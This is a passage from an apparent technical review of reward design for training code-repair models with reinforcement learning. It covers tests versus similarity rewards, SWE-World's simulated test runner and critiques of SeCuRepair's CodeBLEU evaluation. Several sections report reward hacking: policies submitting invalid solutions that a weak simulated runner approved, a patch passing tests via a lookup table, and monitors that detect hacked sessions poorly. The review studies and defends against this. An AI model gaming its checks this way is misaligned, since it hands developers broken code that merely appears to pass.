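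A monitor could instead read the whole session. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 synthetic coding sessions, 249 of them without reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score, averaged over hacked and honest sessions, of 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared several. GRPO already samples several attempts at each task, so a monitor could compare those, but one this weak would let many exploits through.

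### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to act against its developers' intentions in other settings. Rajan cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, among the evidence that hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to broader misalignment.

It isn't known whether similarity rewards can cause anything comparable, though there is some reason to expect a weaker effect. A policy that detects a test and changes its behaviour is plainly evading the task, whereas one that adds a needless null check or imitates the developer's style may look much like one that is trying and failing. Writing comments to sway a language-model judge would be closer to evasion. This is speculation, and testing it would require training models on test-based and similarity rewards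 and comparing their behaviour outside coding.

### SWE-World's simulated test runner

Some tasks have tests that nobody can run because the program no longer builds or an old dependency is missing. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict what would happen if the code ran. The agent edits real files, but one model predicts the output of any command that would run the program, and a second model replaces the test runner. The second model takes the issue, the reference patch, the agent's patch and the tests as input, and writes a report predicting which tests would pass. It then gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that all of them would pass and 0 otherwise.

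To train the simulated runner, Sun and colleagues collected real test results and had another model write reasoning that led to each one. The 32-billion-parameter version matched the real test results on 75.4% of held-out attempts, and the 72-billion-parameter version matched them on 77.0%. Of the patches that the smaller version marked as passing, 77.9% passed the real tests.

That last figure depends on how many of the patches are good. The published scores imply that about 55% of the held-out patches passed the real tests, and that the smaller runner approved about 27% of those that failed. If it made errors at the same rates on harder tasks, where only 10% of patches pass, only about a quarter of the patches it approved would really pass. A simulated runner's approvals are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where training depends most on correctly identifying the few patches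 that work.

Training on these rewards still improved the agent. Measured by real tests, a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 52.0% of SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning in the simulated environment and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues did not report the same reinforcement learning with real tests, so how much the simulator's errors affected the result is unknown. They did compare simulated and real sessions for the supervised stage, where an agent fine-tuned on 5,700 simulated sessions solved 52.2% of the benchmark and one fine-tuned on the same number of real sessions solved 51.4%.

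A weaker version of the runner, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, led to clear reward gaming. After about 20 training steps, the policy began to submit short, invalid solutions that the runner wrongly approved. In a separate comparison with less training data, adding reasoning raised the runner's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. But Nemotron-Cascade's policies improved with a judge that wrote out no reasoning, so leaving it out doesn't always make training collapse.

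Even a perfect simulator would repeat the errors of the tests it imitates, so it would approve the check for `n == 1000`. It also needs tests to read, so it would not help with vulnerabilities that have no exploit test unless somebody wrote one. It might help where a public exploit test exists but won't run, as with 250 of the 442 public exploit tests in Wei and colleagues' collection. Sun and colleagues evaluated the simulator on ordinary GitHub issues, so its accuracy on exploits is unknown.

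### Tests first, similarity second

If a designer has both tests and a reference patch, adding the two scores can let a failing patch with high similarity beat a passing one, as it could in PPOCoder. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as a gate instead, so that a secondary score can't make up for failing them. They cite Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model's reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests. With similarity as the secondary score, a simple version is

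$$R = T\,(1 + \lambda s)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the patch passes all tests and 0 otherwise, $s$ is its similarity to the reference, and $\lambda$ is a small weight such as 0.1. Every passing patch then scores at least 1 and every failing patch scores 0. Failing patches get no credit for resembling the reference, so a group in which everything fails provides no training signal.

The alternative $R = T + \lambda s$ also ranks every passing patch above every failing one if $\lambda$ is below 1, but it ranks the failing patches by similarity. The policy can therefore still learn when no patch passes, but it earns reward for near misses.

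Both formulas have a less obvious problem when every patch in a group passes the tests. Suppose the policy samples the developer's fix to `copy_name` twice, the equivalent fix once, and the check for `n == 1000` once. All four patches pass the tests in the table, so their rewards differ only because of similarity.

| Patch | Tokens matched | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix (each copy) | 53 | +0.90 |
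| Check for `n == 1000` | 51 | −0.30 |
| Equivalent fix | 49 | −1.51 |

The correct equivalent fix gets the largest penalty. Making $\lambda$ smaller doesn't help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. Designers can avoid this by ignoring similarity in groups where every patch passes, or by leaving out the division so that a small $\lambda$ has only a small effect.

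Similarity might still expose some patches that pass by cheating. Rajan found one that answered the tested queries from a 16-entry table, and such a patch would probably look nothing like a developer's fix. But an unusual correct solution would also score low, so low similarity is a better reason to run more tests on a patch than to reduce its reward.

SynthFix combines its reward signals in a weighted sum, so they all need to be on a common scale. Nemotron-Cascade 2 avoids this requirement by using the judge and the tests in separate training stages.

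### Which signal suits which condition

Masud and colleagues advise designers to start from the most reliable check that the task allows.

| Condition | Main signal | Secondary signals |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are cheap to run | Test results | Similarity or step-by-step scores, to give denser feedback |
| Tests are expensive | Test results, used selectively as a gate | Whether the model found the right files, or a learned judgement |
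| Tests are missing or weak | Similarity to the reference | A learned judgement where overlap with the reference is a poor guide |

The first row is sound, because tests can tell an equivalent fix from a near miss and similarity often can't. But SWE-RL's and Nemotron-Cascade's ablations did not include a run trained on real tests, so they don't directly measure how much real tests improve a policy. Rajan's results show that wrong patches can pass the tests, a failure that Masud and colleagues leave out when they list only sparse feedback and cost as the recurring failures of execution rewards. Before training, a designer should try to get wrong patches past a sample of the test suites, and should run every test on the reference patch.

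When tests take a lot of resources to run, SWE-World offers an option that the table leaves out. A simulated runner can cover tasks whose tests won't run, while real tests on a smaller set show how often the simulator is wrong. This takes fewer resources than making every task runnable, but the collapse with the weaker runner shows that the simulator needs checking both before and during training.

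The advice for cases without tests has the least support. Similarity can still be computed, but it gave the inverted null check in `store` a higher reward than the equivalent one, and in Nemotron-Cascade's ablation, a learned judgement had at most a small advantage. Some missing tests can also be written with enough effort, since Wei and colleagues wrote some of their exploit tests from scratch.

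When only some training tasks have tests, a designer can reward patches by test results on those tasks and by similarity on the rest. GRPO compares patches only with others for the same prompt, so the two rewards don't need a common scale. But GRPO also normalises rewards within each group, which gives both kinds of group equally large advantages. If similarity is less trustworthy, the designer has to multiply the advantages in the similarity-scored groups by a smaller weight, because normalisation would cancel any uniform scaling of the similarity scores.

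## Checking whether a higher score means better patches

Even when most training tasks have no tests, a designer can find out how far to trust a similarity reward. The designer needs a few hundred patches already known to be correct or incorrect, and checks before, during and after training. Masud and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a reward should also report how well its ranking of patches agrees with a trusted measure, such as test results. They also recommend checking whether reward and accuracy diverge during training, and judging each component of the reward by its effect on the real goal instead of on the combined score.

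### Ranking patches before training

The check can start with about 50 faults that have exploit and functional tests, so that the labels don't depend only on reading the patches. For each fault, the designer collects patches that the reward is likely to confuse. Mechanical changes to the reference patch, such as swapping the branches of an `if` and inverting its condition, produce equivalent rewrites. Changing one operator, constant or variable can produce near misses, but some of these changes are harmless, so the tests have to confirm that the fault remains. The set should also include the unchanged function and a padded patch, which is a wrong fix with extra checks.

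For faults with several hunks, the check should also include partial repairs, in which some hunks match the reference and the rest are missing. Such faults are too common to leave out. Yang and colleagues found that 39.33% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul and 47.07% of those in PrimeVul needed changes in more than one place.

Let $P$ be the set of pairs $(a, b)$ in which both patches address the same fault, $a$ is correct and $b$ is wrong. The ranking accuracy of a reward $r$ is the share of pairs in which the correct patch scores higher, with ties counting as half:

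$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\left(\mathbf{1}[r(a) > r(b)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r(a) = r(b)]\right)$$

The correct and wrong patches being compared must address the same fault, because GRPO only compares patches for the same prompt. A correlation over the whole collection can be misleading. Suppose correct patches score 0.92 and wrong ones 0.95 on an easy fault, while correct patches score 0.50 and wrong ones 0.55 on a hard fault. If most patches for the easy fault are correct and most for the hard one are wrong, score and correctness are positively correlated overall, even though wrong patches score higher than correct ones on each fault.

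The numbers in the next table are invented. They illustrate what a designer might find by comparing one equivalent rewrite with three wrong patches for each of 50 faults.

| Wrong patch | Pairs | Equivalent rewrite scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| Padded wrong fix | 50 | 33 (66%) |
| Unchanged function | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| All | 150 | 82 (55%) |

This reward scores the near miss above the correct patch in 78% of cases, a serious fault that the total hides. Adding exact copies of the reference to the correct patches would hide it further. Copies always get the top score, so they would win all 150 of their comparisons and raise the total to 232 out of 300, or 77%. The designer should therefore leave copies out and report each kind of wrong patch separately.

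Low accuracy on one kind of patch matters more if the policy writes that kind often. Handmade patches don't show how often it does, so the designer should also sample a group of patches per fault from the starting model, label them with the tests and compute the accuracy again. Pairs from the same fault may share a patch and so are not independent, which means that resampling whole faults gives a fairer estimate of the uncertainty than resampling single pairs.

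Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the differences between scores, but GRPO's advantages do, so the average advantage of the correct patches is a useful second figure. For `copy_name`, suppose a group contains the equivalent fix, the near miss and the unchanged function. Token matching gives them advantages of +0.20, +1.11 and −1.31. The equivalent fix is correct and has a positive advantage, so training would make it slightly more likely, but only because the group includes the unchanged function. Once the policy stops returning unchanged code, the group contains only the other two patches, and the equivalent fix gets an advantage of −1. The designer therefore needs to repeat the check with patches from later in training.

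### Following a second measure during training

A rising reward shows only that the policy is getting better at earning the reward. To tell whether the patches are improving, the designer needs a measure that is not part of the reward, ideally the share of patches that pass exploit and functional tests on a fixed set of held-out faults. Checks have to be fairly frequent because the reward can peak early. Yang and colleagues report that SeCuRepair's reward reached its best value by about step 30, so a check every five steps would have given about six readings by then.

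Small test sets make these readings noisy. With 100 faults and a pass rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a fall to 25% might be due to chance. Comparing results fault by fault helps. If 12 faults go from passing to failing and four go the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. That is a good reason to read the 12 patches, but it doesn't prove that training has gone wrong.

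Simple counts can help identify the cause. A growing share of unchanged functions suggests that the policy is avoiding risky edits, while more null checks per patch may mean that it adds familiar guards regardless of the fault. Patch length and the number of comments are also worth recording. These counts don't measure correctness, but they require no build environment, so the designer can compute them for every patch.

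The held-out faults stop being a fair test if the designer uses them to choose the reward weights or the final checkpoint. The final evaluation needs faults that were not used for either choice.

### Testing the finished model

After training, each sampled patch should face both an exploit test and the program's functional tests, since either alone can accept a bad patch.

Reviewers can then look for problems the tests miss. They need the vulnerability report, the function, its callers and the patch, without the name of the system that wrote the patch. They mainly judge whether the vulnerability is gone and whether legitimate behaviour still works. Showing them the developer's fix only afterwards is better, because otherwise they may judge how closely the patch resembles it. If there is time to review only some patches, those for which the reward and the test results conflict are the most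 informative.

The benchmark must suit the model. PATCHEVAL's exploit tests cover Go, JavaScript and Python, so they can't test a model trained on C and C++. ARVO is a better source for such a model. To test SeCuRepair on ARVO, the designer would have to exclude projects in the training data and select faults that can be fixed by changing one function.

### What SeCuRepair's scores measure

Yang and colleagues evaluated SeCuRepair mainly by CodeBLEU, which averages two text scores, a tree-match score and a data-flow-match score. They used two test sets of C and C++ functions. One comes from BigVul. The other, PrimeVul-AVR, contains 1,554 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from projects outside the BigVul training data.

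| System | BigVul | PrimeVul-AVR |
|---|---|---|
| FAVOR, fine-tuned repair model | 25.78 | 11.77 |
| VulMaster, fine-tuned repair model | 26.33 | 11.62 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 25.90 | 23.41 |
| SeCuRepair, supervised fine-tuning only | 29.62 | 25.92 |
| SeCuRepair, with reinforcement learning | 36.13 | 31.27 |

SeCuRepair scores 6.5 points higher than its fine-tuned counterpart on BigVul and 5.4 points higher on PrimeVul-AVR. Yang and colleagues trained this counterpart separately, on all 6,104 training examples. Reinforcement learning started from a different checkpoint, which scored lower on BigVul (27.57) because it had learned from a smaller set of examples with written reasoning.

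The training clearly raised CodeBLEU, and the better base model doesn't explain SeCuRepair's lead over VulMaster. Yang and colleagues rebuilt VulMaster on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SeCuRepair's base model, and the better of two versions scored 26.94 on BigVul. All of SeCuRepair's gains over the baselines in the table were also statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems case by case.

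Whether it produced more working repairs is much less clear, because the results were graded with CodeBLEU, which shares three of the reward's four terms (BLEU, tree match and data-flow match). Yang and colleagues also used CodeBLEU to select the warm-start data, keeping only examples that scored above 0.5.

This overlap matters most for the experiment that replaced a reward based only on BLEU with the full reward. CodeBLEU on BigVul rose 3.14 points, from 31.95 to 35.09. Tree match and data-flow match have equal weights and together make up half of CodeBLEU, so a rise of 6.3 points in each would produce the whole gain even if the text scores stayed the same. The result shows that rewarding structural similarity increases it. To show more, Yang and colleagues would have to report the terms separately and include a measure outside the reward.

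The paper reports a relative gain of 7.67%, but a rise from 31.95 to 35.09 is 9.8%. The 7.67% is probably left over from the October 2025 version, which reports the same figure for a reward without control flow. That version gives gains of 34.52% and 31.52% over the best baselines on the two test sets. If the baseline scores have not changed since then, SeCuRepair scored about 35.4 and 30.8 in that version, and adding control flow raised these scores by 0.7 and 0.5 points. Control flow is the only reward term that CodeBLEU does not contain, so this gain owes less to overlap between the reward and the metric than the other gains do. However, it is small enough that it could be chance variation between training runs.

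### How well CodeBLEU tracks correctness

Earlier studies compared similarity scores with better evidence of quality, such as test results and programmers' ratings. In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with tests. They plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions to four problems and found that the distributions overlapped, so no cut-off cleanly separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. In 2022, Mikhail Evtikhiev and colleagues compared several metrics, including CodeBLEU, with programmers' ratings. On CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks, a difference of less than five points in any metric was too small to identify the better model with 95% confidence.

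Both studies are about writing short programs, so their numbers don't carry over directly to vulnerability repair. They still suggest caution about the 3.14-point gain from the full reward, and even about gains of five or six points, particularly since the models in those studies had not been trained on the metric.

SeCuRepair's own results are another reason for caution about CodeBLEU scores. On BigVul, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 24.49 without fine-tuning, and GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, scores only 1.4 points more. Both may repair vulnerabilities about equally badly, or CodeBLEU may be too insensitive to show the difference. SeCuRepair also beats GPT-5 mini, which wrote its warm-start examples, by 36.13 to 30.96. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, not from the teacher. That is probably true of the gain in CodeBLEU,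 but GPT-5 mini had no training on this reward, so we can't tell from this result whether SeCuRepair became better at repair or better at writing what these developers write.

The references also contain errors. According to audits cited by Ouchebara and Dupont, most of BigVul's vulnerability labels are wrong, so a higher similarity score on BigVul may often mean a closer match to a change that fixed no vulnerability. Yangruibo Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul partly to reduce such errors, so the gain on PrimeVul-AVR is more informative.

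The breakdown by fault type needs care too. Yang and colleagues stress the improvement on SQL injection, where CodeBLEU rose from 0.201 to 0.430, but the test set has only two such functions. The larger groups are more reliable:

| Fault | Functions | Fine-tuned only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing outside a buffer | 230 | 0.273 | 0.313 |
| Reading outside a buffer | 174 | 0.276 | 0.359 |
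| Using memory after freeing it | 57 | 0.265 | 0.272 |

A short bounds check often fixes the first two faults, while the third may require working out which part of a program still holds a pointer. The policy might have learned to repair buffer faults, or only that developers often add bounds checks. Exploit tests could distinguish the two by showing whether the checks use the right limits.

### What the human raters compared

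The strongest evidence for SeCuRepair is the human study of 309 cases, because people can recognise equivalent code that gets a low CodeBLEU score. Yang and colleagues drew the cases at random from PrimeVul-AVR, and the four raters had at least two years of experience in software security and C or C++ programming. For each case, the raters saw the vulnerable code, the developer's fix and the patches from three systems in random order. They scored each patch from 1 (not at all similar to the developer's fix) to 5 (does exactly the same thing).

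| System | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeCuRepair | 9 | 121 | 124 | 24 | 31 | 57.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 127 | 104 | 31 | 19 | 49.8% | 16.2% |
| VulMaster | 83 | 164 | 47 | 12 | 3 | 20.1% | 4.9% |

Yang and colleagues call a patch that scores 3 or more a workable draft. SeCuRepair produces 25 more of these than GPT-4o, a lead of eight percentage points, which is about two standard errors if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. But a score of 3 means a partial fix, so some of these patches may leave the vulnerability open. If we count only scores of 4 and 5, the lead shrinks to five patches, about half a standard error.

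SeCuRepair got more scores of 5 than GPT-4o (31 against 19), which counts in its favour. But GPT-4o got more scores of 4, and neither difference is large for a sample of this size. The paper's introduction describes SeCuRepair as on par with GPT-4o, which fits the table better than the later claim of superior performance. Being on par with GPT-4o is still a respectable result for a model with 7 billion parameters, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the study included no newer general model.

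The human ratings also suggest that CodeBLEU exaggerates SeCuRepair's lead. On PrimeVul-AVR, SeCuRepair scores 7.9 CodeBLEU points above GPT-4o, which scores 11.8 points above VulMaster, so the first gap is about two thirds of the second. The average human ratings are 2.83 for SeCuRepair, 2.63 for GPT-4o and 1.99 for VulMaster, which makes the first gap less than a third of the second. We would expect this difference if SeCuRepair had learned partly to score well on CodeBLEU, but three systems are too few to establish that.

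Yang and colleagues could test this with data they already have, which includes ratings and CodeBLEU scores for 927 patches, three for each function. They could compare patches for the same function and calculate, for each pair of systems, how often the higher-rated patch also has the higher CodeBLEU score.

The ratings measure how closely a patch resembles the reference patch, so one that removes the vulnerability in a different way could get a low score, and one that reproduces an incomplete reference patch could get a 5. Yang and colleagues explain that verifying a patch's behaviour takes a lot of time, and that they want to give developers useful drafts rather than replace them. A score of 3 may be good enough for a draft, but then the study should measure whether the draft saves a developer time, since checking a plausible partial fix can take longer than writing a correct one.

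The raters may also have seen patches from an earlier model. The October 2025 version reports the same number of cases and the same shares of workable drafts (58%, 50% and 20%), but its reward had no control-flow term, so Yang and colleagues may not have repeated the study after changing the reward.

### Renaming a variable

Renaming a local variable is a simple way to check for dependence on surface wording. Yang and colleagues did this in two experiments that provide quite different evidence.

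The first produced the finding that older fine-tuned models failed in 40 to 70% of cases after a renaming. It covered only ten functions, so the range means four to seven failures. Yang and colleagues chose functions that the models had repaired correctly before the renaming, so the results could only stay the same or get worse. Renaming variables in functions that the models had failed to repair might have turned some failures into successes, and a fair estimate of the effect would count those too. The paper's first author judged the new patches.

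In the second experiment, which included SeCuRepair, Yang and colleagues replaced the first local variable in each PrimeVul function with a random string and measured CodeBLEU again. SeCuRepair's score fell by 3.39% and VulMaster's by 14.75%. These must be relative changes, at least for VulMaster, whose original score was only 11.62. In points, SeCuRepair's score fell by about 1.1 and VulMaster's by about 1.7, a much smaller contrast.

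SeCuRepair's lower sensitivity to names is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the structural reward made the difference. SeCuRepair's base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is newer and larger than VulMaster's CodeT5 and may have been less sensitive to names from the start. The comparison lacks a version of SeCuRepair trained with fine-tuning alone, or with only BLEU as the reward. A designer who repeats the test should also rename the variable in the reference patch. Otherwise CodeBLEU's text terms will fall even when the model writes the same repair with the new name.

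Running tests would make this experiment more useful, because the designer could count how many patches stop blocking the exploit after a renaming. That count would show whether the repair skill itself depends on names.

### The reply about cost

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward and their automatic evaluation both rely on static similarity. Running the code would give the ground truth, they write, but it is "computationally expensive and brittle in practice", and large collections such as BigVul often lack complete build environments. They accept a noisier reward so they can train on more data, and describe the reward as a middle ground between copying text and judging repairs without any reference.

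This is a good reply as far as training is concerned. Reaching the peak at step 30 took about 246,000 patches, at 8,192 per step. Building and testing that many C programs would be a huge job, even if the environments existed.

The argument is much weaker for evaluation, which needs only a few hundred patches. Testing one patch from each of two models on 300 vulnerabilities takes 600 runs, and ARVO already supplies C and C++ programs that can be rebuilt. Many of those cases will be unsuitable because they need changes in several functions or come from projects in the training set. Somebody would also have to check that the functional tests are adequate. This would still take days or weeks, but it would show whether the model with the higher score writes better patches, which an increase in CodeBLEU cannot show.

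### Training with a random reward

Even if tests show that SeCuRepair repairs more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, the improvement could come from something other than the information in the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever it contained. The table shows the gains from this and other rewards on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

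| Reward given for | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 points |
| Answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

The random run suggests that most of the 29.1-point gain in the first experiment didn't require a reward based on the right answers. Without that run, the researchers might have attributed the whole gain to the use of right answers.

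In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the useful effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. With the common limit of 20%, the rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, those limits are 1.08 and 0.72. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule never blocks an increase for this token, but it does block decreases beyond 0.72. Random rewards favour no answer on average and push probabilities up and down equally often. Because the rule blocks only some of the downward pushes, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

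One such likely habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing Python code as part of its reasoning without running it, was useful. Shao and colleagues found that answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would add about eight points, so the increase in code explains only part of the 21.4-point gain.

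Researchers dispute the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning the model had seen test problems in its original training. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, and reports no sign of overlap between its own training data and the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

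The prompt can also change the effect of random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions led to sharply different results, although neither the reward nor the strings contained any mathematics. SeCuRepair's prompt and warm start call for a diagnosis before the patch, so training with random rewards might strengthen that habit too.

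A good control for a repair model would still give 0 to code that doesn't parse, but shuffle the remaining scores among the valid patches in each group. The policy would still learn to write valid code, and the advantages would stay the same size, but a patch's score would no longer depend on how well it matches the reference. The runs with real and shuffled scores should start from the same checkpoint and last for the same number of steps. If they end with the same share of patches passing the tests, similarity added nothing that the tests could detect. If the real reward does better, the difference estimates what similarity added. A third run that continues with BLEU alone would show how much the structural terms add and whether SeCuRepair's 3.14-point gain came partly from longer training.

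Random rewards seem less likely to have a large effect on SeCuRepair than on the mathematics model. SeCuRepair uses the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Shao and colleagues found that only non-random rewards clearly improved general Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports only marginal gains for an instruction-tuned version of the mathematics model. But none of these experiments involved code repair.

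Old test data is another reason to run the control. *Checking the Checkers* warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. BigVul dates from 2020, and its fixes, like PrimeVul's, come from public repositories that may be in Qwen2.5's training data. Keeping training and test projects separate prevents leaks during SeCuRepair's own training, but not during Qwen's original training. Yang and colleagues report exact-match rates below 5% for all models, so the models can have recalled few patches word for word. A model might still remember what kind of fix a function needed. Testing on vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's release would rule this out.

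Shao and colleagues also recommend testing rewards on several model families, because rewards that helped Qwen often did nothing for Llama or OLMo and sometimes made them worse. Yang and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, citing the cost of reinforcement learning. With limited computing time, shorter runs on a second family, one with the real reward and one with the shuffled reward, would be more useful than trying to raise CodeBLEU further on the same model.
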